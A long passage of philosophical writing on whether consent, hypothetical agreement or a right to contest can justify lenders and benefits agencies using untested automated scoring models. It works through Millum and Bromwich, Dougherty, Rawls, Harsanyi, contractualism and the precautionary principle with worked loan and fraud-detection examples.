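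This account makes consent to an untested model fairly easy. The applicant must understand that she is letting a computer score her from her records, and the lender must not hide anything relevant that it knows. The first requirement still rules out some apparent consent. Millum and Bromwich imagine a patient who agrees to let a doctor "draw" his blood because he thinks she is an artist planning a sketch, and so has not permitted the needle. A loan form that mentions "an automated check" may have a similar defect if the applicant pictures a computer confirming her address, while the lender means that a vendor's model will read two years of her bank transactions. The right test is what the words communicate to an applicant in that context, so a lender cannot rely on their broadest possible meaning.

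Dougherty thinks both positions are too simple. He agrees that a person who asks for consent has duties to help the other decide, and that consent fails if it results from a breach of those duties. But he adds that the person consenting must be in a good enough position to choose, regardless of who is to blame if she is not. The trapped refugee does not meet this second requirement. He also thinks people can consent to risks they cannot fully understand. A patient who cannot follow an explanation of an operation's side effects can still accept them, provided she knows roughly how likely and how bad they are.

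The loan applicant may not know even the rough size of the danger. The worst outcome she can think of is a wrongful refusal, which would cost her £2,000 in wages and leave a mark on her file. This gives her an upper limit on the harm, even if she knows nothing about its probability. An upper limit might be enough for a loan of this size, because Dougherty lets the required knowledge vary with the choice. He compares the sobriety needed for getting a tattoo with that needed for riding a roller coaster. Under unawareness, however, she cannot be sure of the limit. If the lender also passed its scores to landlords and employers, and nobody had thought about the effects, her estimate of £2,000 could be far too low.

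### When only one side is in the dark

Dougherty has his own pair of cases. In 1900, before anyone has discovered that radiation is harmful, a researcher gives a patient a radium enema after disclosing every danger he knows of. In 2000, another researcher gives a patient a radium enema, knowing that the radiation is harmful but not saying so. Only the second patient can complain that the researcher failed in a duty to him. Like the drug cases, this pair suggests that people can consent despite ignorance that both sides share, but not when one side exploits the other's ignorance.

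The lending case complicates this. Suppose first that the lender does not know how often its model misjudges delivery riders, and does not say so. The applicant does not know the rate either, but the lender knows that nobody has checked it. This is highly relevant to her, and she will probably assume that somebody has. Millum and Bromwich describe how silence misleads in this way. If a consent form leaves out the severe headache that follows up to a third of lumbar punctures, most people will take it to mean that there is no such risk. The lender must therefore tell the applicant that it does not know the rate, even though she does not know it either.

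Suppose the lender could have measured the rate for a few thousand pounds but chose not to, and truthfully tells the applicant that it doesn't know. On Millum and Bromwich's account, the lender has not exercised illegitimate control, because it cannot control her decision by withholding information it does not have. They think a negligently ignorant researcher is at fault in another way, but their account of validity still gives a lender a reason not to measure the rate. Dougherty's account handles this better, since the duty to disclose covers facts the lender could reasonably be expected to know.

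The vendor may have run its own tests, found that the model often rejects delivery riders who would have repaid, and told nobody, so that neither the lender nor the applicant knows. Millum and Bromwich consider a research participant whose acquaintance has read an unpublished study about a drug's risks, and they find it implausible that the acquaintance's knowledge would invalidate the participant's consent. But a vendor, unlike the acquaintance, earns money when applicants accept the model, and it is one of the parties whose power their consent is supposed to justify. If an applicant's consent is meant to entitle the vendor to judge her, then the vendor is among those who receive that consent, and its silence should count as withholding information. A lender that wants to rely on consent would need the vendor's test results or a contract that requires the vendor to share them.

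### False beliefs and deal-breakers

Arnon Keren and Ori Lev argue that whether ignorance undermines consent depends on what the person consenting believes. Their paper, *Uncertainty, error and informed consent to challenge trials of COVID-19 vaccines*, is part of an exchange about deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines. It distinguishes *error*, which is having a false belief, from *suspending ignorance*, which is having considered a question and formed no belief either way. A volunteer who knows that she doesn't know whether a vaccine works can allow for that when she decides, but one who wrongly believes that it works cannot allow for a mistake she is unaware of. Error therefore often undermines consent, while suspending ignorance does not.

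This explains why it matters that the lender discloses its ignorance. If an applicant wrongly thinks that someone has tested the model on people like her, telling her that nobody has replaces her error with suspended judgement. Disclosure does less about faults that nobody has thought of. To suspend judgement about whether the model might classify rent as gambling, she would have to consider the question, and she has not. Keren and Lev defer discussion of questions that a person has never considered. Even if she has suspended judgement about whether the model has any unknown faults, that is too general to be enough. Everybody knows that machines go wrong, and if knowing that were enough, nobody's consent could ever fail through error.

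James Stacey Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, separates autonomy from consent. A person is autonomous in a decision if she directs herself to make it, and she can do that even with false beliefs about medicines or models. Only someone who sets out to control her decision can compromise her autonomy. Taylor compares two doctors who know that a drug can cause sexual side effects, which their patient has said he will not accept. One compromises the patient's autonomy by lying so that he will take the drug. The other gives him a list that happens to omit the side effects and is too lazy to correct it, but does not compromise his autonomy, because this doctor doesn't care whether he takes the drug.

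Consent requires more than making one's own decision, because it also depends on facts the person may not know. Taylor describes a woman whose religion forbids anyone to cut human skin intentionally. She agrees to a biopsy because she thinks it involves only a tube down the throat, and her doctor does not know she has misunderstood. She made her own decision, but on Taylor's view she did not consent to the incision, because it was a *deal-breaker*, a fact that would have changed her mind. Not all deal-breakers invalidate consent, since a person who agrees to date Jill has consented even if they would have chosen Jack had they known he was available. By the same reasoning, an applicant who discovers a cheaper lender the next day has still consented to the model, but her consent would be invalid if she discovered that the model lowers people's scores for donations to her church and she would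 never have agreed to that.

These accounts differ on whether the same signature counts as valid consent. The table describes a case in which the applicant would have asked for the loan officer if she had known the true error rate.

| | Nobody knows the rate, and the lender says so | The lender knows the rate and hides it | The lender could easily have measured the rate, and says it doesn't know |
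|---|---|---|---|
| Standard view | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Millum and Bromwich | Valid | Invalid | Valid, though the lender is at fault |
| Dougherty | Valid if she knows the rough size of the risk | Invalid | Invalid |
| Keren and Lev | Valid | Invalid if she assumes there is no known problem | Valid |
| Taylor | No consent | No consent | No consent |

Taylor's row follows from a literal reading and seems too strict in the first column. If the lender says that the rate could be anything and the applicant agrees anyway, she has an unknown rate in mind, and a high rate is within what she accepted. With that change, she can consent in at least some cases where the odds are unknown under every account except the strict standard view. Under these accounts, hiding a known rate can also defeat her consent. The applicant cannot tell from the lender's words which column describes her case.

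### Consent to a system that will change

The model may change after the applicant has agreed to its use. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* discusses medical systems that continue to learn after a hospital has installed them. Such a system can suddenly lose abilities or develop new biases. A patient who returns to the same clinic may be treated differently than before, and two hospitals that started with the same system may end up with different ones. A standard leaflet about the treatment may therefore not be enough for informed consent. Lending models change too, since a vendor can update a model at any time.

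Steinberg's *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024) calls this the problem of radical ignorance. A person who agrees to use a system that will change its own workings cannot know what she is agreeing to for the future, so fully informed consent is impossible. Steinberg observes that people are radically ignorant in other settings where their consent still seems valid. To explain this, Steinberg proposes that consent can be valid without being perfectly informed under certain institutional conditions that protect autonomy. The remedy would then be to improve the institution rather than try to give people knowledge that nobody has.

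Biobanks, which store tissue samples and medical data for later research, show what such conditions might be. A donor cannot know what scientists will want to study in fifteen years. As *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* points out, a patient who agrees to research on diabetes may not foresee that her data will help train an algorithm for an unrelated disease or a commercial product. Under *broad consent*, she permits unspecified future research within general categories. Some projects use *dynamic consent*, in which she can change her preferences online as new uses arise, or *tiered consent*, in which she chooses how much to share.

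Broad consent usually comes with other protections, which make up for what a biobank donor could not know when she signed. The biobank restricts itself to certain purposes, which rules out some of the uses she might not have foreseen. An ethics committee reviews the plans for later studies, which did not exist when she donated. If she hears of a study she dislikes, she can withdraw. It is at least plausible that her consent is valid because of these protections.

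Some evidence suggests that experts judge biobank consent in this way, although it could be read differently. Millum and Bromwich describe a study in which Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt asked an expert panel which facts a donor must understand. The panel settled on a list with at least 70% agreement. The researchers then showed the panel that a third of potential donors did not understand everything on the list, even after reviewing the material and retaking the test. For several items, more than 30% of the panel were unwilling to exclude people who had not understood them. They may have trusted the protections around the biobank, or they may have thought, as some of them suggested and as Millum and Bromwich believe, that donors must be told more than they must understand.

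A lender could copy some of these protections. It could promise to use the applicant's data only for this loan, and it could pay an independent reviewer to test each update before the updated model scores anyone. Withdrawal is harder to copy, because a donor can leave a biobank without losing anything she needs, while a borrower who leaves the scoring system loses access to credit. A biobank also rarely decides anything about its donors. Broad consent is therefore a better precedent for letting a lender train its next model on old records than for letting that model decide loan applications.

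*Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025) comes close to arguing that these protections alone justify some uses of AI and that the signature adds nothing. A hospital that uses software to warn staff about patients at risk of sepsis cannot let each patient opt out, and it should justify the software with evidence that it is safe, effective and fair. If a doctor has good reason to think a tool is faulty, asking patients to agree to it would not make it acceptable to use. Consent has a role where patients reasonably want different things, such as whether to talk to a chatbot before seeing a therapist, but only once the evidence for the tool is good enough.

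This is right about faulty tools, but untested tools are different. Patients can take unproven drugs if they agree and the researchers run a proper trial. A lender could similarly try a new model on a limited number of willing applicants, have a loan officer check each refusal, and stop if the refusals look wrong. The review limits the harm, and consent determines who is exposed to it. Both are needed, because no reviewer can tell whether a particular applicant would rather have a quick answer from an untested model or wait for one from a person.

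### Consent to whoever decides next

So far the applicant has agreed to a single decision, and that kind of consent is usually specific. In one of Millum and Bromwich's examples, a man who says yes to a kiss has not agreed to a kiss tomorrow or to a haircut. But suppose the applicant's loan comes with a credit card, and the agreement lets the lender rescore her every month with whatever model it is then using, and cut her limit or raise her rate based on the new score. She has given the lender authority over a series of later decisions that neither side can list in advance.

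In his *Second Treatise* of 1689, John Locke made consent of this kind the basis of government, arguing that nobody can come under political power without it. He needed a great many people to have consented, so he counted even travelling on a country's roads as tacit consent. The philosopher A. John Simmons replied that staying in the country where one was born is not usually a choice to accept its government. He argued that silence can be consent only if the person knows that somebody is asking, can object fairly easily and will not suffer terribly for objecting. Few citizens have ever been in that position, so Simmons concluded that few have consented to their states.

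A lender has a stronger claim to consent than Locke's government, because the borrower signs an agreement. The lender loses that advantage if it later writes that it has changed its model and will treat continued use of the card as acceptance. Locke similarly argued that people consent to a government by using its roads. A borrower who owes £3,000 on the card cannot easily object if objecting means repaying it all at once.

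Open-ended consent also has unwritten limits. Dougherty discusses a person who agrees to let a friend surprise her. If the surprise is a punch, she can fairly protest that she did not agree to this, because she had a certain class of surprises in mind. Similarly, the borrower has in mind a lender that reassesses her ability to repay, so her agreement does not cover using her score to set her insurance premium. It is harder to decide whether her consent covers honest mistakes. Footballers who accept a referee also accept some wrong decisions, and an authority whose decisions bound people only when they were correct would hardly be an authority. But footballers know from years of watching referees roughly how often they err and how much those errors usually matter, while a borrower who agrees to all future models has no such experience of them.

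Courts will often hold the borrower to the agreement anyway. American contract law generally binds consumers to terms they have not read. Barnes, in *Form Contract Consent and the Doctrinal Ordinariness of Limited Awareness*, argues that this is consistent with other doctrines that bind people with incomplete knowledge. Under the doctrine of "conscious ignorance", for example, a person who goes ahead knowing that there are gaps in her knowledge cannot later escape by claiming she was mistaken. Dougherty reaches a similar moral conclusion about people who skip terms of a reasonable length, because they are responsible for not knowing what they could have read. Neither argument helps the lender much here. No borrower could have read about a model that nobody had built, and a court may enforce her signature because commerce depends on signatures, whether or not she has morally permitted what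 follows. Pozen and Levinson (2026) classify the legal strategies for strengthening consent or coping with its failure, but leave open whether these are enough to protect vulnerable parties.

### Whether consent works only when little is at stake

Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that consent can legitimate most of the automated systems that matter. Consent must be informed, but many people don't know that a system is judging them, and some will never understand a complex model well enough to consent meaningfully, however good the explanations become. Consent must also be voluntary, which requires reasonable alternatives. People may have no alternative because there is only one provider, as with a defendant whose court uses a risk assessment tool, or because every provider in the sector uses automated systems. An alternative may also be impractical, such as a school without algorithmic admissions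 that is too far away. Poor and marginalised people have the fewest alternatives, so a consent standard would imply that they are the most likely to be subject to illegitimate power. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent is at best suitable for low-risk systems, which people can reasonably go without.

Consent requires less understanding than they suggest. A patient can consent to an anaesthetic without knowing how it acts on the brain, which even anaesthetists do not fully understand. The patient needs a description of what the doctor will do and an honest account of what the doctor knows about the risks. A lender that uses a model nobody can interpret could give applicants the equivalent on the same form where it discloses that it uses one.

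The part about alternatives is stronger, although it also needs narrowing. A man with a burst appendix has almost everything at stake and no reasonable alternative to surgery, yet surgeons rightly act on his consent, so high stakes and a lack of options cannot be enough to invalidate consent. His agreement looks much worse if the surgeon will operate only if he accepts an untested robot, when she could just as easily operate by hand, because she has used his need for the operation to get permission for something else. The same test makes sense for lenders. An applicant's consent to the model resembles consent to the robot if a human decision would cost almost nothing extra, but the lender has a better reason for not offering one if it would double the price of every small loan.

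It also matters what the decision maker owes her. Dougherty describes a popular approach to coercion in which a proposal is coercive if refusing it leaves a person below some baseline, such as the position she would be in if everyone did their duty. A private lender does not owe the applicant £8,000, so refusing to be scored does not leave her below that baseline. A benefits agency does owe an eligible claimant her benefit. If the agency will pay only those who accept an automated decision, a claimant who refuses loses something she was entitled to, and her acceptance is worth very little. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* likewise says that, in public services generally, consent to an AI system is in effect meaningless if the government keeps no alternative running.

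The baseline test is too generous to lenders in one respect, because it considers each of them separately. No single lender owes the applicant a decision by a human being, but together they have left her without one. A vendor that sells the same model to ten lenders bears more responsibility than any of its customers, since the model's faults affect her at every lender that uses it. In the original case, every lender open to her scores applicants by computer, so her signature on the form shows only that she would rather be scored than go without the car. Her signature would be much better evidence of consent if at least one of those lenders still employed a loan officer to decide applications.

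## Whether agreement people would have given can justify imposed risks

A loan applicant signs a form, but some automated systems make decisions about a whole population, and nobody could get everyone's consent. Suppose a benefits agency with a million claimants wants an automated system to replace the caseworkers who check claims for fraud. If the agency needed every claimant's consent, any one of them could stop the change. But the same rule would let any claimant veto the caseworkers, who also make mistakes. Hansson describes the same deadlock in ordinary life: you could forbid me to drive in your town, and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal.

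Many philosophers therefore turn to *hypothetical consent*, the agreement that people would give under specified conditions, whether or not they gave it.

### What an imaginary agreement can do

People are not bound by an agreement they would have made but did not make. Ronald Dworkin pressed this objection in 1973 with the example of a painting. On Monday, its owner does not know that it is valuable and would sell it for $100. On Tuesday, he learns what it is worth. On Wednesday, somebody who made no offer on Monday cannot demand the painting for $100 on the grounds that the owner would have accepted then.

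Surgeons operate on unconscious patients who would have agreed to it, but they rely on what the particular patient wants, and only because nobody can ask her. The agency could ask any of its claimants, and some would refuse.

John Rawls revived the idea of a social contract in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he regarded the imaginary agreement as a thought experiment for working out what our convictions about justice imply. He did not claim that it creates obligations. On this reading, hypothetical consent waives no rights and gives the agency no new entitlement, so it cannot establish legitimacy. It might still justify the system by showing that every claimant has good enough reason to accept it.

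To decide whether hypothetical agreement can justify an imposed risk, we need to know what the claimants would accept, which depends on what we imagine them knowing. Fried observes in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that defending the result of such a thought experiment mostly means defending the choice of what its participants know.

### A million claimants behind a veil

Assume for now that the caseworkers are slow but never ruin anyone. Suppose also that the automated system would pay everyone sooner, which is worth 1 unit of utility to each claimant, but would falsely accuse 1 claimant in 10,000 of fraud. About 100 people would lose their benefits and then their homes, a loss of 5,000 units each.

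Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*. They do not know their class, talents or values, and they have no basis for estimating their chances of ending up in any particular position. He argued that they should follow maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. He gave three conditions that make this reasonable: they have no reliable probabilities, they can accept the worst outcome of the cautious option and care little for gains beyond it, and the other options could have outcomes they could not accept. He later said the first condition matters much less than the other two. His argument for caution would therefore largely hold even if the choosers knew their odds.

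Rawls meant this for a society's basic institutions, not for software, and he said that maximin is not generally a suitable guide to choices under uncertainty. But his choosers insist on a guaranteed social minimum, and the automated system would take that away from about 100 people. The choosers would therefore keep the caseworkers, or accept the system only if it could not push anyone below the minimum. They would have much less reason to object to automated car loans, because a refused applicant keeps her basic liberties and her social minimum. They would still object if the model shut some groups out of fair opportunities.

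Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, keeps the veil but changes the rule. Each chooser assumes an equal chance of turning out to be any of the *n* people in the society, and maximises expected utility. If person *i* would have utility *u*ᵢ, then

EU = Σ (1/*n*) × *u*ᵢ = (1/*n*) × Σ *u*ᵢ,

which is the average utility of everyone in the society. For the agency, the gains add up to 1,000,000 units and the losses to 500,000. The average claimant gains half a unit, so Harsanyi's choosers accept the automated system.

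Harsanyi shares the usual objection that maximin would require a New Yorker to turn down an excellent job in Chicago because the plane there might crash. Giving the worst-off person absolute priority also has disturbing results. If two patients have pneumonia and there is only one dose of an antibiotic, it must go to the one who is already dying of cancer and would gain a few months, not to the one it would restore to health.

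Harsanyi is also a Bayesian, so he thinks that people who refuse to use probabilities still act as if they had some. Those who follow maximin behind the veil act as if they were almost certain to be the worst-off person in society, and he sees no justification for that.

The encyclopedia defends Rawls by arguing that the choice behind the veil, unlike a decision to fly to Chicago, cannot be repeated or renegotiated. Buying home insurance is not irrationally timid, and it makes sense to protect one's basic liberties similarly. This is a good defence of caution, but not obviously of maximin. If losing one's home is catastrophic, Harsanyi can assign it a very large negative utility, and maximising expected utility will then favour caution too. He says that maximin is reasonable only where it recommends roughly the same choices as maximising expected utility.

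*The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (Moehler 2018) argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about moral ideals, although their dispute appears to be about how to choose in ignorance. On this reading, Rawls's model represents autonomy and reciprocity, while Harsanyi's represents an impersonal concern for everyone. Harsanyi's text partly supports this, since he notes that equal chances can also express the purely moral principle that everyone's interests have the same weight. If they are used that way, no discovery about anyone's actual odds could refute them.

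Some positions fall between Rawls's and Harsanyi's. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak uses a different theory of risk to argue that the interests of worse-off people should get more weight, but not absolute priority. In *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Stefánsson (2019) allows the choosers to dislike unknown probabilities, as most people in Ellsberg's urn example did, and derives a form of egalitarianism that differs from both Rawls's view and Harsanyi's. *Original Position Arguments* describes an emerging view that such arguments may not single out any one principle of justice.

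Hansson argues that hypothetical consent cannot justify risks because the participants have no decision rule in common, and nobody has shown that people with different rules would reach agreement. If we stipulate that they all use the same rule, they will agree, but the rule alone then settles the matter and the hypothetical contract adds nothing. An agency could therefore get whichever answer it liked by choosing a theorist whose rule produces it.

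### Complaints before and after

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon does not use the veil of ignorance. On his *contractualism*, an act is wrong if every principle that permits it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on her own behalf, and nobody may add up the complaints of different people. Roughly, a person cannot reasonably reject a principle if every alternative would burden somebody else much more than the principle burdens her.

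Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, explains that contractualists disagree about when to compare these complaints. *Ex ante* contractualists compare them before anyone knows how things will turn out, so each person discounts a possible harm by its improbability. A claimant's complaint about the automated system is then 5,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.5. Her complaint about keeping the caseworkers is 1, the gain she would miss, so nobody can reasonably reject the automated system. *Ex post* contractualists look at what each principle does to people in the end. A woman who has lost her home has a complaint of about 5,000, and nobody on the other side has a complaint larger than 1, so the agency must keep its caseworkers.

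Each version gives the wrong answer in some cases. In a case by Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, a hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine. Only you can remove it, but doing so will give you pneumonia. The mine will do ten times as much harm to whoever hits it. Ex ante, each labourer has a 1% chance of suffering a harm of 10, so each has a complaint of 0.1 against your 1, and you may leave the mine there. This seems wrong, because you know that one of them will be maimed, and not knowing which one hardly makes it matter less.

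Johann Frick describes a case that counts against ex post contractualism. A virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of two vaccines. The first saves them all but paralyses one leg of every child. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Most people would choose the second for their own child. But about 1,000 children would then die, and because death is worse than a paralysed leg, ex post contractualism requires the first vaccine.

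The ex ante version might also permit painful medical experiments on a few people chosen at random, since everyone might expect to benefit from the research. Frick replies that each stage of a policy must be justifiable to everyone at the time, and the experimenters could not justify the procedure to the person undergoing it. On that test, the agency could not defend evicting a claimant on the ground that her odds were good when it installed the system.

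Fried argues that neither the ex post nor the ex ante version gives contractualists what they want. Ex post, almost any useful activity harms somebody, who can then reject it. Ex ante, if everyone faces the same odds, each person's expectation is the average, so contractualists reach the same conclusion as Harsanyi.

The two give different results when the odds are unequal. Suppose that 50 of the 100 ruined claimants are among the 50,000 delivery riders with irregular pay from apps. Each rider's risk is 1 in 1,000, which means an expected loss of 5 units against a gain of 1, or a net loss of 4. The average over all claimants is still a gain of half a unit, so Harsanyi's choosers still accept the system. But the riders can reasonably reject it ex ante, since the other claimants can each expect to gain less than 1 unit. They can make that complaint only if somebody has broken down the figures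 by type of pay. Otherwise each rider appears to face the same 1 in 10,000 risk as everyone else.

### Taking the probability away

Suppose the system is new and nobody knows how many people it will ruin. The middle column of the table is based on equal odds for everyone.

| Test | Rate known to be 1 in 10,000 | Rate unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility | Accept, for an average gain of 0.5 | No answer without an estimate of how many people are ruined |
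| Ex ante contractualism | Accept | Nobody can discount the complaints |
| Ex post contractualism | Reject | Depends on whether anyone will be ruined |
| Maximin | Reject | Reject, if the caseworkers ruin nobody |

If *p* is the probability of ruin, the system is worth having ex ante only when 5,000 × *p* is less than 1, so *p* must be below 1 in 5,000. If the agency's analysts can say only that *p* lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, a claimant's expected result ranges from a gain of 0.95 to a loss of 4, and the ex ante argument cannot settle whether the system is worth having.

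Harsanyi gives a chooser an equal chance of being each claimant, but this doesn't determine how many claimants the system will ruin. He would have her assign subjective probabilities to that number as well. If she treats every number from zero to a million as equally likely, she expects half the claimants to be ruined and refuses. If she considers only two equally likely possibilities, that the system ruins nobody or that it ruins 300 people, she expects an average gain of 0.25 and accepts.

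Ex post contractualism appears to do better, because it never discounts complaints by their probability. But it needs a foreseeable set of outcomes, and here it is possible that nobody will be ruined. We could count every possible victim as an actual one, but real caseworkers also ruin people occasionally, so both options would have victims with equally serious complaints. Since contractualists may not add complaints together, they cannot treat 300 victims as worse than 3. Scanlon proposed letting numbers break such ties, but here nobody knows the numbers. Maximin also ranks the two options equally once the caseworkers can ruin someone.

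Suikkanen proposes a synthesis in which people object afterwards to both the harm they suffered and the risk they lived under. If a man plays Russian roulette on someone and the gun does not fire, his victim still has a complaint. The synthesis can explain why Frick's second vaccine is acceptable, because under the first one every child lives with the certainty of paralysis. But Suikkanen measures the seriousness of a risk partly by its likelihood, so the synthesis also depends on *p*.

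A simpler idea is that people have a right not to face more than a certain level of risk. Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, shows that this fails even when the probabilities are known. Suppose a man picks a revolver at random from a huge collection, only one of which holds a bullet, and fires it at a sleeping neighbour. If the collection is large enough, the neighbour is less likely to be killed by the shot than by a fire started by someone making toast. Any threshold that permits making toast therefore permits firing the revolver, even though the man wrongs his neighbour by doing so. A threshold also favours spreading risk across many people. Dumping a chemical in a river may expose each of a million people to a one-in-a-million risk, and if the risks are independent, there is a 63% chance that it harms at least one of them. Smith therefore looks for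 a second kind of risk, based on what is normal rather than what is probable.

The agency can save the ex ante argument by showing that the rate is below 1 in 5,000, without knowing the exact rate. If the true rate were 1 in 5,000 or higher, a trial on 15,000 claimants would have less than a 5% chance of ruining nobody, so a clean trial of that size would be fairly good evidence that the rate is lower. A clean trial on 1,000 claimants would be very weak evidence, because even at a rate of 1 in 5,000 it would happen about 82% of the time. A clean trial on ordinary claimants would leave the riders' rate unknown unless enough riders took part.

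### One claimant and the average

Even a well-measured rate describes a group rather than an individual. In *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, Burri (2022) argues that principles about permissible risks should not depend on the size of the risk that an individual imposes, because that number is usually not available.

Burri gives the example of someone who walks a pit bull called Faustus and wants to know how dangerous this is. National statistics suggest about 1.4 accidents per million hours of dog-walking. Faustus belongs to a breed with a bad reputation and lives in a crowded city, which should raise the figure. But he is also good-natured and nearly always on a leash, and his owner is experienced, which should lower it. The owner could look for studies of every factor, but this would take a lot of time and might not turn up any.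 The owner could instead guess, multiplying by ten for the breed and by two for the city, then dividing by five, two and two for the rest. These guesses cancel out exactly, but they could be far off, since the true factor for the breed might be a thousand. Or the owner could keep the national figure, knowing that it describes an average walker.

Burri argues that even a perfect statistician would usually decline to give a number if she could see that five factors matter but had data on only one or two. The individual risk would then be indeterminate. If permissibility depends on that risk, it would also be indeterminate whether the owner may walk the dog, which is hard to believe. Harsanyi would say that the statistician's bets reveal a probability anyway. Burri replies, citing the philosopher Hugh Mellor, that forcing people to choose odds presupposes that they have the beliefs those odds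 are supposed to measure.

Sometimes knowing the average risk is enough. If an experienced dog-walker has a friendly Labrador on a leash in an empty country lane, every factor lowers the risk, so the average is a safe upper limit. The risk is harder to judge when some factors raise it and others lower it.

Burri discusses the person who imposes the risk, but the same gap exists for those who bear it. Suppose a claimant delivers food for an app and shares an address with someone convicted of fraud, but has kept every payslip for eleven years. The agency may know the rate for all claimants and even for riders, but neither is her own rate, so an ex ante contractualist who discounts her complaint by 1 in 1,000 is using the riders' average.

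Burri proposes relying on rules of due care, such as leash laws, instead of individual risks. Society-level data must show that the total danger is low enough if people generally follow the rules, and that no other workable set of rules would keep it similarly low with less interference. People should normally obey the rules, except where a rule's purpose clearly does not fit their case. A retired police dog handler may skip a compulsory training course for new owners. A beginner who can't hold back an aggressive dog should not adopt it, even if he would always leash it.

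This would work well for a scoring system with a long record. A regulator could set rules on testing and data. Address matches are meant to catch people who hide a shared household, so the agency would have to make an exception for the rider when the match has only found a lodger. The proposal works less well for a new system, because there are no society-level data to base the rules on. Burri offers it for activities that society already regulates defensibly, and admits that other cases may need something different.

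### A fair share of the risks

Hansson starts from a presumption that nobody may expose another person to risk, and asks when something overrides it. Total benefits that exceed the total risks are not enough. Suppose a chemical plant has a gas leak. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas over 10,000 neighbours, each of whom then has a 0.1% chance of dying. Venting would kill about ten people on average, so minimising expected deaths means sending in the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send him, because doing so would be unfair to him.

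Requiring every risk to benefit each person exposed to it would be too strict, since it would stop nearly all traffic. Hansson therefore lets people exchange risks. For example, one person may live near a factory whose products she never uses, while using the products of another factory that pollutes someone else's air. Hansson's final proposal is that a risk is acceptable only if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. The word "equitable" rules out a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society.

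Half of this test can be applied without knowing the probabilities. Judging whether the automated system benefits a claimant requires some idea of her chance of ruin. But anyone can see that the agency saves the caseworkers' salaries while the claimants bear the unknown danger, and can ask for a different division. The agency could promise to repay every wrongly accused claimant promptly and in full, and never to cut anyone's income below subsistence while it recovers a debt. If those promises reduced the loss from 5,000 units to less than 1, every claimant would be better off whatever the rate of wrongful accusations.

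### Whose attitude to risk should count

Where some danger remains, someone has to decide how much weight to give it. An agency with a million cases can reasonably think in averages. Hansson notes that the best argument for maximising expected utility depends on large numbers. If seat belts are expected to cut road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will in fact survive each year. But a claimant has only her own case, and faster payments to 9,999 strangers don't make up for her eviction.

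In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a government can either cut air pollution, which would lengthen the average life by six months, or prevent fatal road accidents, which would lengthen it by three months. Someone who is neutral about risk prefers cleaner air, while a sufficiently cautious person prefers safer roads because they prevent a rare disaster. Buchak holds that we should judge the effects on people by their own attitudes to risk when we know those attitudes, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Luc Bovens argues that someone who decides for another person may reasonably be more cautious than that person would be.

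A lender can learn which risks applicants would accept by offering them a choice between the model and a loan officer. The agency has to run one system for everybody, and some of its claimants are more willing to take risks than others. Following Buchak's default of assuming caution would protect the cautious claimants, while the risk-tolerant ones would wait a little longer for their money. That seems right when the cautious claimants have so much more at stake. But it is an argument about fairness between the two groups, and the risk-tolerant claimants have not agreed to it, even hypothetically.

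### Whether precaution escapes the problem

The precautionary principle seems to fit cases like these. In the version that governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Hansson similarly argues that scientists rightly demand strong proof before they treat a claim as established, but that a policymaker who ignored every warning short of that standard would be neither rational nor moral. If three caseworkers report that the system has mistaken backdated wages for hidden income, the agency should suspend those accusations without waiting for a statistically significant result.

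This is good advice, and it does not depend on maximin. It helps the agency decide when to take a danger seriously, but not whether to install the system. Some people decide that with a stronger version of the principle, which forbids an activity until someone has proved it safe. This is maximin with the burden of proof on the new activity. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that it tends to forbid everything, because the alternatives are rarely safe either. Nobody has proved that the caseworkers are safe, and a claimant who waits six weeks for money may lose her home too.

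The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has suggested a middle course: apply precaution only where Rawls's conditions for maximin hold. They hold for the agency if its system is new and its caseworkers ruin nobody, because there are no reliable odds, the claimants can live with slow caseworkers and would gain little from faster payment, and ruin is intolerable. They do not hold for the car loan. The worst outcome the applicant can foresee is a wrongful refusal that costs her £2,000 in wages, which is bad but not ruinous for most people, and a cheap loan by the afternoon is worth a good deal to her. On this version of the principle, the agency should keep its caseworkers, but the principle does not apply to the lender.

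Gardiner's version therefore chooses maximin, but only in the cases where it is most plausible. He adds that the outcomes must be realistic, so that people cannot block everything by citing far-fetched disasters. Someone then has to judge which disasters are realistic, and that is a rough judgement of probability. If nobody at the agency has imagined that a change in payroll codes could turn backdated wages into evidence of fraud, nobody will consider whether that disaster is realistic.

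## Why a right to contest might justify power without consent

Even if an applicant never gave valid consent to the lender's model, she may be able to contest its decision, that is, challenge the refusal so that somebody reviews, corrects or reverses it. Some philosophers think this ability can provide much of the justification that people usually expect from consent. If they are right, the lender's power over her could be justified even though she never agreed to it and nobody knows how often the model is wrong.

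### Power that people can challenge

The best-known argument of this kind is in Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997). Pettit considers a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave does as he likes, but only as long as the master lets him, so Pettit concludes that he is not free. For Pettit, a person is free when nobody can interfere with her *arbitrarily*, meaning at their own discretion and without being forced to take account of her interests and opinions. He calls this freedom *non-domination*.

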